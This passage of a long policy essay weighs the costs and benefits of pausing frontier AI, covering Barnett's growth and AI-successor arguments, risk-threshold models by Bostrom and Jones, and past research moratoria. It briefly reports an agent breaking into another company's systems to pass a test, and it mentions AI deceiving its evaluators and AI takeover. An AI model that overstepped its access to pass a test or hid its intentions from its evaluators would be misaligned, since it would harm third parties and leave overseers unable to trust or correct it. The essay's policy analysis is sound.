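Research could meet that threshold. If AI researchers found ways to double output per unit of capital twice, from one third to four thirds, growth at 5 per cent depreciation would be about 28 per cent a year, even if they discovered nothing more. If they kept making discoveries, growth would keep rising. So Barnett's prediction is possible, but it depends mostly on cheap machines and fast research. The model also assumes that machines can do everything. As long as some essential task needs people, that task will hold back the rest, as it has in software.

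Barnett doesn't expect any of this soon. One definition of transformative AI requires growth of 20 to 30 per cent a year, and in a comment on that definition he put his median date for reaching it at around 2045. By that estimate, AI is not yet close to being the source of nearly all growth. A five-year pause beginning in 2027 would end in 2032, more than a decade before that date. If the pause delayed the whole boom by five years, the lost output could still be large, and whether a given risk justifies that loss is a separate calculation.

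### Would growth continue during a pause?

A reader of Barnett's post argued that a pause would still leave plenty of economic growth. If AI stayed at the level it reaches in 2027, he wrote, companies would keep adapting it to new uses such as robotics, and growth would rise comfortably above 5 per cent a year. He expected robots to replace at least 10 per cent of manual labour by 2030 even with a pause, because present AI is intelligent enough and the remaining engineering problems are fairly ordinary. Without a pause, robot makers might even have a reason to wait, since the AI of 2028 would learn new jobs faster than today's.

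Barnett was very sceptical about the 5 per cent, and confident that robots won't replace 10 per cent of today's manual labour by 2030, with or without a pause. He pointed out that many proposals would limit the supply of chips, which robot developers also need. Robotics is limited more by a shortage of data than of computing power, so it would slow down less than language models. But developers produce much of that data in simulations, which need many chips.

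Barnett's rejoinder is good, but how strong it is depends on the proposal. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a company could still train a small model to control a robot's arms, but it couldn't fine-tune a frontier model to plan the robot's day. The draft treaty exempts specialised applications from its research ban, but it would still do more harm to robotics because its limit on training runs is lower and inspectors would supervise most of the powerful chips. A government that wanted to protect robotics could leave the chip supply alone and regulate only the largest training runs, but that would make it harder to catch rule-breakers.

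The reader's 5 per cent is just as uncertain. He gave no calculation for it, and American firms' slow adoption of AI so far is a reason to doubt it. Someone who expects existing AI to transform the economy should think a pause would sacrifice relatively little. A pause would sacrifice more if existing AI is nearly useless without further breakthroughs, but those breakthroughs may also be further off.

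### Can people keep the useful AI and stop the dangerous kind?

Advocates of a pause often want to keep specialised systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Barnett thinks this would preserve only a small part of AI's benefit. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, he argues, because the scanners also needed an industry that could liquefy helium on a large scale. Better medical AI would likewise be held back by shortages of everything else it depends on. General-purpose agents would be far more useful because they can do many kinds of work, and people fear them for the same reason. In his view you "can't eliminate the danger without making them less useful".

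Barnett is right that the ability to plan and carry out a long project is both valuable and dangerous, but an agent's goals matter too. An employer gains nothing from an agent that breaks into another company to pass a test, as OpenAI's did. If researchers could make agents reliably stay within their instructions, the agents would be safer and more useful. His argument is therefore stronger against the hope that narrow AI can replace general AI than against the hope that general AI can become safer.

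The MRI example also weakens his case for hurrying. If progress has to wait for factories, laboratories and trained staff, people could do some of the building and training during a pause. More of what the better AI needs would then be ready when it arrived.

### Did our ancestors make the same trade?

The moral half of Barnett's argument starts with hunter-gatherers. Farming destroyed their world, but he is glad it happened because it led to ours, and he is willing to risk our world for what AI might bring.

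One reader replied that the first farmers planted crops because they expected to eat the bread with their children, not to bring about their own destruction. Barnett accepted that the farmers knew less about the trade than we do, but said it was still a good trade in hindsight. The reader added that most hunter-gatherers never made the trade. Farmers had more children, spread, and killed or displaced them.

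Barnett agreed, and observed that most of humanity isn't developing AI either, so "only a small number of people are" making the trade. This answer helps his opponents more than him, because it is the complaint about consent that Anthony Aguirre made for the Future of Life Institute. The descendants of farmers can approve of farming because they are the ones who exist. Their approval doesn't show whether farming was fair to the people it displaced, and it gives those who would be displaced now no reason to agree.

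Another reader objected to comparing extinction with ordinary cultural change. Children who abandon their parents' customs may disappoint them, but they don't kill anyone. In this reader's view, an AI that killed everyone would have committed an enormous crime, and that alone would make it an unworthy successor. Barnett does call the extinction of our species "very bad" and thinks the risk is small but credible. He denies only that extinction would end everything valuable.

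### What AI successors would have to be like

That denial is the successor argument. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett writes that favouring human values over AI values is largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view. He vehemently disagrees with many people's values but still respects their autonomy and legal rights, and he would extend the same respect to an advanced AI. He also doubts that human nature is much kinder than an AI not aligned with human values. He expects most future relationships, discoveries and joys to belong to digital minds. Robin Hanson similarly regards machines as our descendants.

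The argument requires that AI systems have experiences, or at least interests that matter for their own sake. Nobody knows how to establish this. If they feel nothing, a galaxy full of machines might contain no joy. Even if they feel something, their lives could be miserable or pointless. Being impartial means counting an AI's happiness equally with a person's, but we would still need to know how much happiness there would be.

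Barnett also questions how much people would gain by preventing an AI takeover. A reader argued that even a tiny difference in value between a human future and an AI future would become enormous over billions of years. Barnett replied that preventing a takeover now would probably only delay humans' loss of control, not keep them in charge forever.

An example with invented numbers shows both the strength of this reply and what it leaves out. Suppose a year of human control is worth 1, a year of AI control is worth 0.5, and civilisation will last a billion years. Preventing an AI takeover forever is then worth 500 million, while delaying it by a thousand years is worth 500. But if people use the thousand years to build better successors, whose years are worth 0.51, that improvement lasts for nearly a billion years and is worth about 10 million, or 20,000 times as much as the delay itself.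 So anyone who cares about the distant future should care a great deal about what kind of AI takes over, and a pause might lead to a better one.

In another comment, Barnett puts the chance that all intelligent life dies out this century at about 1 per cent, partly because complex life has survived for hundreds of millions of years. This figure does not measure the chance of human extinction, because a world in which AI had outlived us would presumably still contain intelligent life.

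### The economic argument without the successors

You can accept Barnett's economic argument and reject his views on digital minds. Faster growth would mean better medicine and higher incomes for people alive today, and giving those up would be a real loss, but people have to survive to enjoy them. One reader of his post argued that humans should accept a lower GDP if it notably reduced the chance that everyone would be killed. So a government could use the economic argument to estimate the cost of a pause, but it would also need an estimate of the danger before it could decide.

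The successor argument is much weaker without the economic one. It makes human extinction seem less bad to anyone who accepts it, but it gives no reason to build AI this decade. Digital minds created in 2040 would matter as much as those created in 2030, and civilisation would lose only a tiny part of its future by waiting. Barnett also objects that enforcing an indefinite pause would probably take a worldwide police state, but this objection would apply whatever moral status AI has.

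Barnett can combine the two arguments by counting growth as the reward if AI goes well and AI successors as a consolation if it goes badly. This makes going ahead look better than either argument does alone, but few people will accept both. Someone who supports faster growth because she wants her children to live longer, richer lives would find little comfort in knowing that machines might enjoy the future if her children died.

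## How much risk would justify the cost of delay?

Roughly 62 million people die every year. If a superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, tens of millions of people would die for each year it was delayed. This is the optimists' strongest argument against delay, and its best-known advocate is Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work taught many people to worry about AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares humanity to a heart patient who is considering risky surgery and will die without it.

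### A break-even rule

The patient should wait if the operation is getting safer fast enough. In the same way, a delay to AI is worthwhile if

reduction in the risk of catastrophe × what a catastrophe would destroy > cost of waiting a year × number of years.

Suppose 60 million people die each year and 8.2 billion are alive. If AI would prevent every death as soon as it arrived, and all lives count equally, a one-year delay would lead to 60 million deaths and extinction to 8.2 billion. To prevent as many expected deaths as it causes, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.73 percentage points (60 million divided by 8.2 billion), for example from 10 per cent to 9.27. A five-year pause would have to cut it by about 3.7 points.

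AI probably wouldn't prevent every death. If it prevented a quarter of them, the threshold would be a quarter as high. Even if cures took ten years to reach patients, a year's delay would push their arrival to year 11, and about 60 million people would still die in the extra year, unless ordinary medicine had found the cures by then.

AI would also save nobody if it killed everyone. With a 50 per cent chance of that, going ahead now would save an average of 30 million lives a year, half as many as if there were no such risk. The greater the risk, the fewer lives would be lost on average by waiting.

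Counting all lives equally is also debatable, because most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would kill the young too. If those who die this year would otherwise have lived another ten years on average, and the average living person has 40 years left, counting years of life instead of lives lowers the threshold to 0.18 points. But if AI let everyone live for 1,400 years, as Bostrom supposes, a woman of 90 who died just before then would lose as much as a child, and the threshold would return to 0.73.

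| What counts | Cost of waiting a year | Loss from extinction | Cut in risk needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now; AI prevents every death | 60 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.73 |
| The same, but AI prevents a quarter of deaths | 15 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.18 |
| The same as the first row, but AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone | 30 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.37 |
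| Years of life, at present lifespans | 600 million years | 328 billion years | 0.18 |
| Years of life, if AI gives everyone 1,400 years | 84 billion years | 11.5 trillion years | 0.73 |
| People alive now and 100 billion future people | 60 million lives | 108 billion lives | 0.055 |
| People alive now and 10 trillion future people | 60 million lives | 10 trillion lives | 0.0006 |

### When the long future counts

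The last two rows show how much the answer depends on counting future generations. Bostrom himself made the classic argument for counting them in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003). He began with a seemingly overwhelming case for speed. If ten billion people could live around each star in our supercluster of galaxies, every second of delay in settling it would lose the chance of more than ten trillion lives.

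But galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could cause would last years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years and each year is worth the same, a year's delay loses a billionth of the total, whereas cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it. So Bostrom concluded that one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, and that anyone who wants as much well-being as possible, whoever enjoys it, should always put safety before speed.

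You can reject this if you think we have duties to people who exist but no duty to bring more people into existence. On that person-affecting view, extinction is bad for the people it kills, but the absence of future people harms no one. Bostrom noted in 2003 that people who hold this view have more reason to hurry, because those alive now will benefit only if they survive until the technology arrives. His 2026 paper adopts the view for the sake of analysis and leaves out future generations, so it doesn't contradict his 2003 paper.

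Waiting has drawbacks even for people who care about the long future. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a superintelligence could reduce other dangers, such as those from synthetic biology, so delaying it would prolong people's exposure to them. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, turned this into a rule that humanity should wait as long as the chance of surviving AI is growing proportionally faster than the yearly risk from everything else. If other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, and AI would remove them, a year's delay has to raise an 80 per cent chance of surviving AI to at least 80.08 per cent. That increase is small, but it is far larger than the ten-millionth of a percentage point that would be enough under the calculation in "Astronomical Waste". Binder was surprised by how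 easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

### What is extra wealth worth?

AI could also make people richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction that would justify. In his simpler model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times that person's annual consumption. The expected loss from another year of AI is therefore 1% × 6, or 6 per cent of a year's consumption, and the gain is 10 per cent. In this model, people should therefore go ahead, at least at first.

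They should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the cost then equals the gain. How soon that happens depends on how fast extra wealth loses its value (the curvature of utility), which economists measure with a number, γ. If γ is 1, doubling your income adds the same satisfaction whether you are poor or rich. If γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before.

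If today's consumption is 1 and later consumption is *c*, then with γ at 1, a year of life is worth 6 + ln *c* times yearly consumption. This value reaches 10 when *c* is about 55, after 40 years of AI, by which time the total chance of extinction is one in three. With γ at 2, the value is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when *c* is 1.57, after four and a half years and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. So a modest change in how much people enjoy extra money cuts the acceptable risk by seven eighths. If AI carries a 2 per cent risk each year, the cost is 12 per cent of yearly consumption from the start, and nobody should use it at all with either value of γ.

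In Jones's richer model, people take a single risk of extinction when they adopt AI, and AI can lengthen lives. The model assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
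|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

When γ is above 1, satisfaction has an upper limit however rich people become, which is why infinite wealth is barely better than fast growth in the lower two rows. Longer lives avoid this problem because a lower death rate directly offsets a risk of death. Halving the death rate makes a risk of more than one in four acceptable even to someone who cares little for extra money. The optimist's case is therefore stronger when it rests on medicine rather than GDP.

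Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. With γ at 2 and infinite wealth, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI doesn't lengthen lives, because extinction then counts as a greater loss. If AI does lengthen lives, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too.

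That seems to contradict "Astronomical Waste" because Jones compares using AI now with never using it. If people can have the longer lives a few decades later at less risk, almost nothing justifies a 91 per cent chance of extinction today. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower, but leaves that option out of his model. His cut-offs are therefore useful for arguing against a permanent ban but of little use for judging a pause. Tom Houlden added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* (2024). In August 2025 he corrected an error in his code and found that pausing was best for some of the values he had tried.

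Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Each individual faces the same danger in both cases, but only the first could end humanity. Anyone who thinks this makes the first case worse has reason to set every cut-off lower than Jones does.

### Learning while you wait

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of MIT model an economy over time. Each of its many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more capable the technology has become.

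Nobody knows at first whether there will be a disaster, but the longer none occurs, the less likely one becomes. The worked example starts with a 20 per cent chance of disaster and assumes that a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3 per cent after 40. The example also assumes that half the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and that the damage would be one to five times what they produce.

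If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, every sector should have switched after about 40 years. If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year, that rises to almost 60 years. Faster progress justifies slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage, and because when growth is fast most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefit, faster progress justifies faster adoption.

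With these numbers, the formula implies that every sector should stay on the old technology for about the first 18 years in the slower case and nine in the faster one. That amounts to a long moratorium on use, partly because the example assumes the two technologies start out equally good, so nobody gains by switching early. If AI is already better than what it replaces, some sectors should switch sooner.

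The model is also hard to apply to a pause on training because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, even if none do. This assumption favours delay, but twenty years without an accident would reassure few engineers if nobody had been using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman recognise that people might learn more if a few sectors used it, which would favour careful trials over a complete halt. They also measure damage in lost output, which suits disinformation or cyberattacks better than extinction.

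The case for regulation is easier to accept. Companies bear only part of the damage they might cause, so they adopt the technology too early. A government could tax its use, or allow it in the safer sectors and ban it in the most dangerous ones until the risk falls.

### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom's 2026 paper starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never. The average living person has about 40 years left. If AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, the yearly chance of dying would stay at about 0.07 per cent, and people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching raises life expectancy as long as

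(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97 per cent. If AI extended the 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure shows the problem with maximising life expectancy alone. Few people would approve a drug that killed 97 of every 100 people and gave the other three 1,400 years each, but by the same arithmetic it would slightly raise average life expectancy. Bostrom later considers models in which extra years are worth less to someone who already has many.

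In those models, people can also wait while researchers make AI safer. The table below shows the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* if research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year. The last row uses the same formula with a lower death rate.

| Assumptions | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
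| Benefits count for 3% less with each year they are further away | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, and life after the launch is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years |
| The same, and extra good years lose value the more of them you have | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |
| First row, but with 0.73% to 1% of people dying each year | 9 to 12 years | 17 to 20 years |

The best delay is short when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon falls, and often when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. If research removed half the remaining risk each year, a starting risk of 50 per cent would justify a delay of only 3.9 years. If it removed 1 per cent a year, in Bostrom's basic model it would be best to launch at once. With the 3 per cent discount, the best delay would be 29 years.

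The last row uses more realistic death rates. Bostrom gets his 40 years of remaining life by giving everyone a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. Most people die old, so the average can be 40 years even though only about 0.7 per cent die this year. His assumption makes a short delay look more than three times as deadly as it would be. In the first row, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. With 0.73 per cent of people dying each year, it is best to wait until the risk is about 6 per cent. People alive today would age during a long wait and die at a higher rate, so the last row also includes a rate of 1 per cent, at which it is best to launch when the risk is 8 per cent. Even on Bostrom's own view of what matters, a more realistic death rate lengthens the best delay from months to about a decade.

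Bostrom would develop AI quickly, then pause for a few months or years before releasing it, because he expects safety research to go fastest once there is a finished system to study. His motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would begin much earlier. Bostrom's plan could save more lives than an early pause if developers recognised when it was time to stop and the system were safe to study, but advocates of an early pause doubt both.

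The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a blunter summary in his newsletter, writing that superintelligence could save lives, "so we should go for it" (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*). Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and he observes that people's interests differ, since the old and the sick have less time to wait than the young. But self-interest doesn't settle the matter for everyone. In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent", even though at 58 he has more to gain from haste than most people alive.

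### The number nobody has

Applying the break-even rule requires an estimate of how much a year of delay would reduce the risk, and none of these models supplies one. Jones leaves this effect out, and he describes the yearly risks in his simpler model as "completely made up". Acemoglu and Lensman choose a rate at which people learn whether a disaster is coming, but learning this does not itself make one less likely. Bostrom tries rates of safety progress from zero to 99 per cent a year to see what follows from each.

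Estimates of the total risk, such as Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent, don't show how much a year of delay would reduce it. To cut a 10 per cent risk by 0.73 percentage points in a year, researchers would have to remove about 7 per cent of it. With a 50 per cent risk, removing 1.5 per cent of it would be enough, and with a 1 per cent risk they would have to remove nearly three quarters. Two people who agree that the risk is 10 per cent should still disagree about a pause if one expects a year of research to remove a tenth of it and the other expects a hundredth. If they also count 100 billion future people, removing about half a per cent of the risk is enough, and both should want to wait.

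## Have dangerous technologies been paused before?

A pause can reduce risk only if someone can impose it, and the losses from it will be far greater than planned if no one can end it. The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" said that society had "hit pause on other technologies". In a footnote, the Future of Life Institute gave four examples: human cloning, human germline modification (changing genes that children will inherit), gain-of-function research and eugenics. Some of these examples fit better than others. Eugenics was a movement and a set of government policies that fell into disgrace over decades. The best-known halt to gain-of-function research covered only American funding and lasted three years.

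Some optimists go to the other extreme. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Mechanize founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it decides. Neither claim fits the historical cases.

### Seven months without gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that an altered microbe might escape from a laboratory. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked scientists worldwide to postpone two types of these recombinant DNA experiments. In February 1975 an international meeting at Asilomar, in California, replaced the halt with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged riskier, and only the most dangerous experiments stayed off limits.

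*Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, a study of twelve moratoria by Herzog and Parson (2016), reports that some researchers thought the hazards were exaggerated, but all of them complied. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976 and began revising them within months, as evidence mounted that scientists had overestimated the risks.

The halt did very little harm to research, and by 1982 American regulators had approved human insulin made by bacteria. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Asilomar as evidence that careful controls need not hold back scientific progress, and Scher and colleagues cite it as evidence that scientists may agree to research bans. Both are right, but the conditions for a halt were unusually good. Scientists imposed it on their own work, expected to resume soon, and wanted to avoid harsher rules from Congress.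 They had no influence over the Soviet Union, which was starting a secret programme to develop genetically engineered weapons at about the same time.

### A halt to funding for dangerous viruses

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. The controversial kind makes viruses more contagious or deadlier so that scientists can recognise dangerous strains in nature. In 2011 two teams announced that they had adapted H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets.

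In October 2014, after American government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. It asked scientists who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily. The halt affected 21 projects, but the NIH later let ten resume, including five on MERS. In December 2017 the government lifted the halt and began reviewing risky proposals one by one.

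Laboratories with private or foreign money could continue their experiments during the halt. The loss from the halt is hard to estimate, because nobody knows what the missing experiments would have found. The argument continued afterward, and in May 2025 Trump ordered a new suspension of funding until officials had written a stricter policy.

### Cloned sheep and edited babies

In February 1997 a Scottish team announced that it had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Ten days later President Clinton barred federal money for cloning human beings and asked private laboratories to hold off too. Karpf recalls in *the myth of technological inevitability* that writers in the magazine WIRED insisted nobody could stop scientific progress, and that a rogue laboratory or China would clone humans instead. Nearly three decades later, there is no confirmed case of a cloned human.

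Congress never turned the moratorium into a general ban. In 1998 drug companies and medical researchers helped defeat a bill that would also have stopped research on cloned cells. Several states and many other countries passed laws, but some cover only particular techniques and miss newer ones. Herzog and Parson see a general dilemma, since a broad moratorium stops valuable research and a narrow one gradually loses its effect. A limit on the number of operations in a training run also becomes less effective as algorithms improve.

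In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines already forbade such germline editing, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Earlier that year a group of prominent scientists had called for a worldwide moratorium of perhaps five years. Governments never agreed on one, but most countries that regulate germline editing forbid it.

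The restraint mostly held, but nobody stopped He Jiankui before the babies were born. Punishing the first offender can be enough to protect a ban on cloning or gene-edited babies, because one violation harms a few people and the punishment deters others. Punishment would be of little use if the first violation produced a superintelligence that nobody could control.

### Stopping nuclear tests but keeping the bombs

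The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain voluntarily stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 while they negotiated a ban. The talks stalled, France tested its first bomb, relations between Washington and Moscow got worse, and testing resumed in 1961. That October the Soviet Union set off the most powerful bomb ever exploded. Yet in 1963 the same three countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, though they kept testing underground.

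In 1992 Congress approved a one-year halt to American nuclear tests, and Clinton later extended it while diplomats negotiated a complete ban. They finished the treaty in 1996, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. Eight of them, including the United States, had not done so when Herzog and Parson wrote. The voluntary halts mostly held anyway, although France resumed testing in 1995 and soon stopped again after international protests.

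Herzog and Parson think these halts in nuclear testing helped diplomats by signalling cooperation and showing that stopping was practical. Stopping also became easier over time, because scientists found ways to check old warheads without exploding them.

The nuclear powers gave up tests but kept their weapons. In 1946 the United States had proposed a much more ambitious measure, the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The plan failed. The review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers mostly treat the plan as a cautionary tale, although it also widened the range of proposals that governments could imagine. A pause on AI training is more like the test ban, because companies would keep the models they have.

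### When caution costs lives

Nuclear power is the optimists' main example of caution that did harm. No American reactor that got its construction permit after 1978 started up until 2023. The forum post *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* blames the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for tightening its rules until new plants no longer made economic sense. Regulation is only part of the explanation. Utilities had begun cancelling orders before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected and borrowing had become expensive.

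Estimates of the harm vary widely. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, who blamed Germany's closures for about 1,100 deaths a year, first put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, but revised this to €3 billion to €8 billion in the version they published in 2022. Peter Lang estimated in *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates* (2017) that nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths worldwide over three decades if the industry had kept up its early progress. He reached the upper figure by assuming that reactors would have kept getting cheaper and spreading as fast as they did in the 1960s, which few industries manage for so long.

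The German figure is a good argument for counting the people harmed by caution. But the harm also depends on what people use instead. Germany burned coal, which kills people, whereas during an AI pause people would keep using ordinary medicine and existing AI. A pause could mean losing many new cures, but it would not by itself add a new source of deaths.

### Barnett on pauses that never end

In 2023 Barnett divided moratoriums into those that end quickly and those that become indefinite bans. He put recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research in the first group, and nuclear testing, human cloning and germline editing in the second. His account of nuclear testing leaves out the collapse of the testing moratorium in 1961, but other cases support him. An American halt to nuclear tests that was meant to last one year was still in force more than two decades later. In 2011 Germany announced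 a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a complete phase-out.

Herzog and Parson describe two more pauses. In 1983 the parties to an ocean treaty agreed to stop dumping radioactive waste at sea until experts had assessed the risk. The experts reached no conclusion about low-level waste, so the parties extended the halt indefinitely. A second panel worked for six years and found no evidence of significant harm, but the parties banned dumping anyway in 1993.

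The other case is especially relevant to the Sanders–Casar bill. In 1974 Congress imposed a four-month halt on federal funding for research on living embryos and fetuses. Officials lifted it the next year, on condition that an ethics board review every proposal. The board's charter and money ran out in 1980 and nobody renewed them, so in practice funding was halted until Congress made the halt law in 1985. The bill's pause similarly depends on a new department, so Congress could prolong it by withholding the department's money.

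Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Governments could pass an indefinite ban, keep extending a temporary pause, or regulate so strictly that nobody could build anything. He thought a general call for a pause made this more likely. People who feared for their jobs could take up the cause, and nobody knows how to prove that an AI system isn't hiding its intentions. He preferred compulsory liability insurance and licences for deploying powerful systems. He was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm.

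These cases suggest that a halt is more likely to end if it rests on a question that evidence can answer. Experiments showed that recombinant DNA was safer than people had feared. No experiment could answer the moral objection to destroying embryos, and public opposition to dumping outlasted the expert reports. Campaigners for an AI pause raise both questions that evidence could answer and objections that it could not. Barnett's warning therefore applies most strongly to Elmore and De Simone, who would wait for a referendum and a cultural shift. It applies less to a pause that ends after specified safety tests, provided somebody can design tests that a deceptive system could not pass.

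### Can people stop something so profitable?

By 2025 Barnett was making nearly the opposite argument. With Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, he argued that governments can delay, but not prevent, a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They think nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas do the same job, whereas nuclear weapons had no substitute and many countries built them. They accept human cloning as an exception, but say cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country any competitive advantage.

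If this is right, campaigners are very unlikely to cause a permanent ban on AI by accident, which removes the most extreme of Barnett's earlier fears. He could still object to a delay of several decades.

Part of the evidence is that people often invent the same thing independently. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. This shows that the telephone didn't depend on one genius, but no government was trying to stop either man. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects the essay's determinism and argues that people can choose which technologies to develop first. The essay is also a job advertisement, since it ends by inviting software engineers to apply to Mechanize.

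Even nuclear weapons are a mixed example. According to *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. But they did so after other states had the bomb, which is evidence that governments can limit the spread of a very valuable weapon, and much weaker evidence that they can prevent its invention.

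Maas adds that people overlook successful restraint because unbuilt technologies leave few traces. Edward Teller, for instance, planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, made the fullest case that restraint is ordinary (Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*). She listed technologies that she guessed had substantial economic value but that people had held back out of concern for safety or ethics:

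- much medical research, including vaccine trials
- nuclear energy and fracking
- genetically modified food and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population
- nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons
- human cloning and the genetic modification of people
- new recreational drugs
- geoengineering, meaning deliberate changes to the climate
- much of the scientific study of human beings

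Grace also argues that economic pressure is weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. She adds that a maker who understood that an AI would ruin them would have no economic reason to build it.

Her list shows that people don't always build whatever is profitable, but it covers very different degrees of restraint. Fracking became a huge industry in the United States while some other countries banned it, and American farmers widely plant genetically modified crops. Slowing a technology in some places is much easier than halting it everywhere. The list also gives optimists some support. Grace notes that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. Nobody knows whether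 the trials would have produced a vaccine, but the ban may have led to a great many deaths.

### How AI compares

| Case | Who had to stop | Commercial value | Military value | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small research community | Large, but years away | Some | Hard, in ordinary laboratories |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | 21 projects | Small | Some, but a treaty bans biological weapons | Easy from grant records, hard elsewhere |
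| Cloning and germline editing | Many laboratories and clinics | Modest so far | Little in the near term | Hard until a child is born |
| Nuclear testing, 1958 | Three states | Almost none | Very high | Easy for large explosions |
| American nuclear power | Dozens of utilities | High, but with good substitutes | Little | Very easy |
| Frontier AI | A few leading companies, mostly in two countries, with others close behind | Very high, and already earning money | Potentially very high | Fairly easy for large training runs, hard for small ones and for research |

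The number of actors and the ease of detection are the factors most favorable to pausing AI, as long as training needs huge numbers of chips. The least favorable factor is AI's value, since no case in the table combines high commercial value, high military value and the lack of a good substitute.

Encryption may be the failed case that most resembles AI, and Barnett and colleagues also cite it. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and prosecuted developers, but the policy collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Copied model weights would spread in the same way. But training a frontier model requires specialised machines that inspectors can look for.

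According to Verfassungsblog, three things helped single countries or institutions hold back in the past: a long development period with an uncertain payoff and no profits along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. Maas, writing in 2022, judged all three weak or absent in AI. The first two are still weak or absent, because every new model is a product and several companies compete to build the next one. Public aversion has probably grown since then, judging by the polls that campaigners cite.

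Advocates of a pause argue that AI is unlike any earlier technology, which sits awkwardly with their use of earlier technologies to show that governments can stop it. The more valuable AI is, the less we can infer about it from a ban on cloning babies. Barnett's comparison with electricity makes the problem worse, because nobody has ever halted anything that useful.

Advocates can answer that AI is exceptional in danger as well as value. Suppose a government expects to gain *B* if a technology goes well and to lose *C* if it goes badly, which has probability *p*. Leaving rivals aside, it should stop if

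*pC* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

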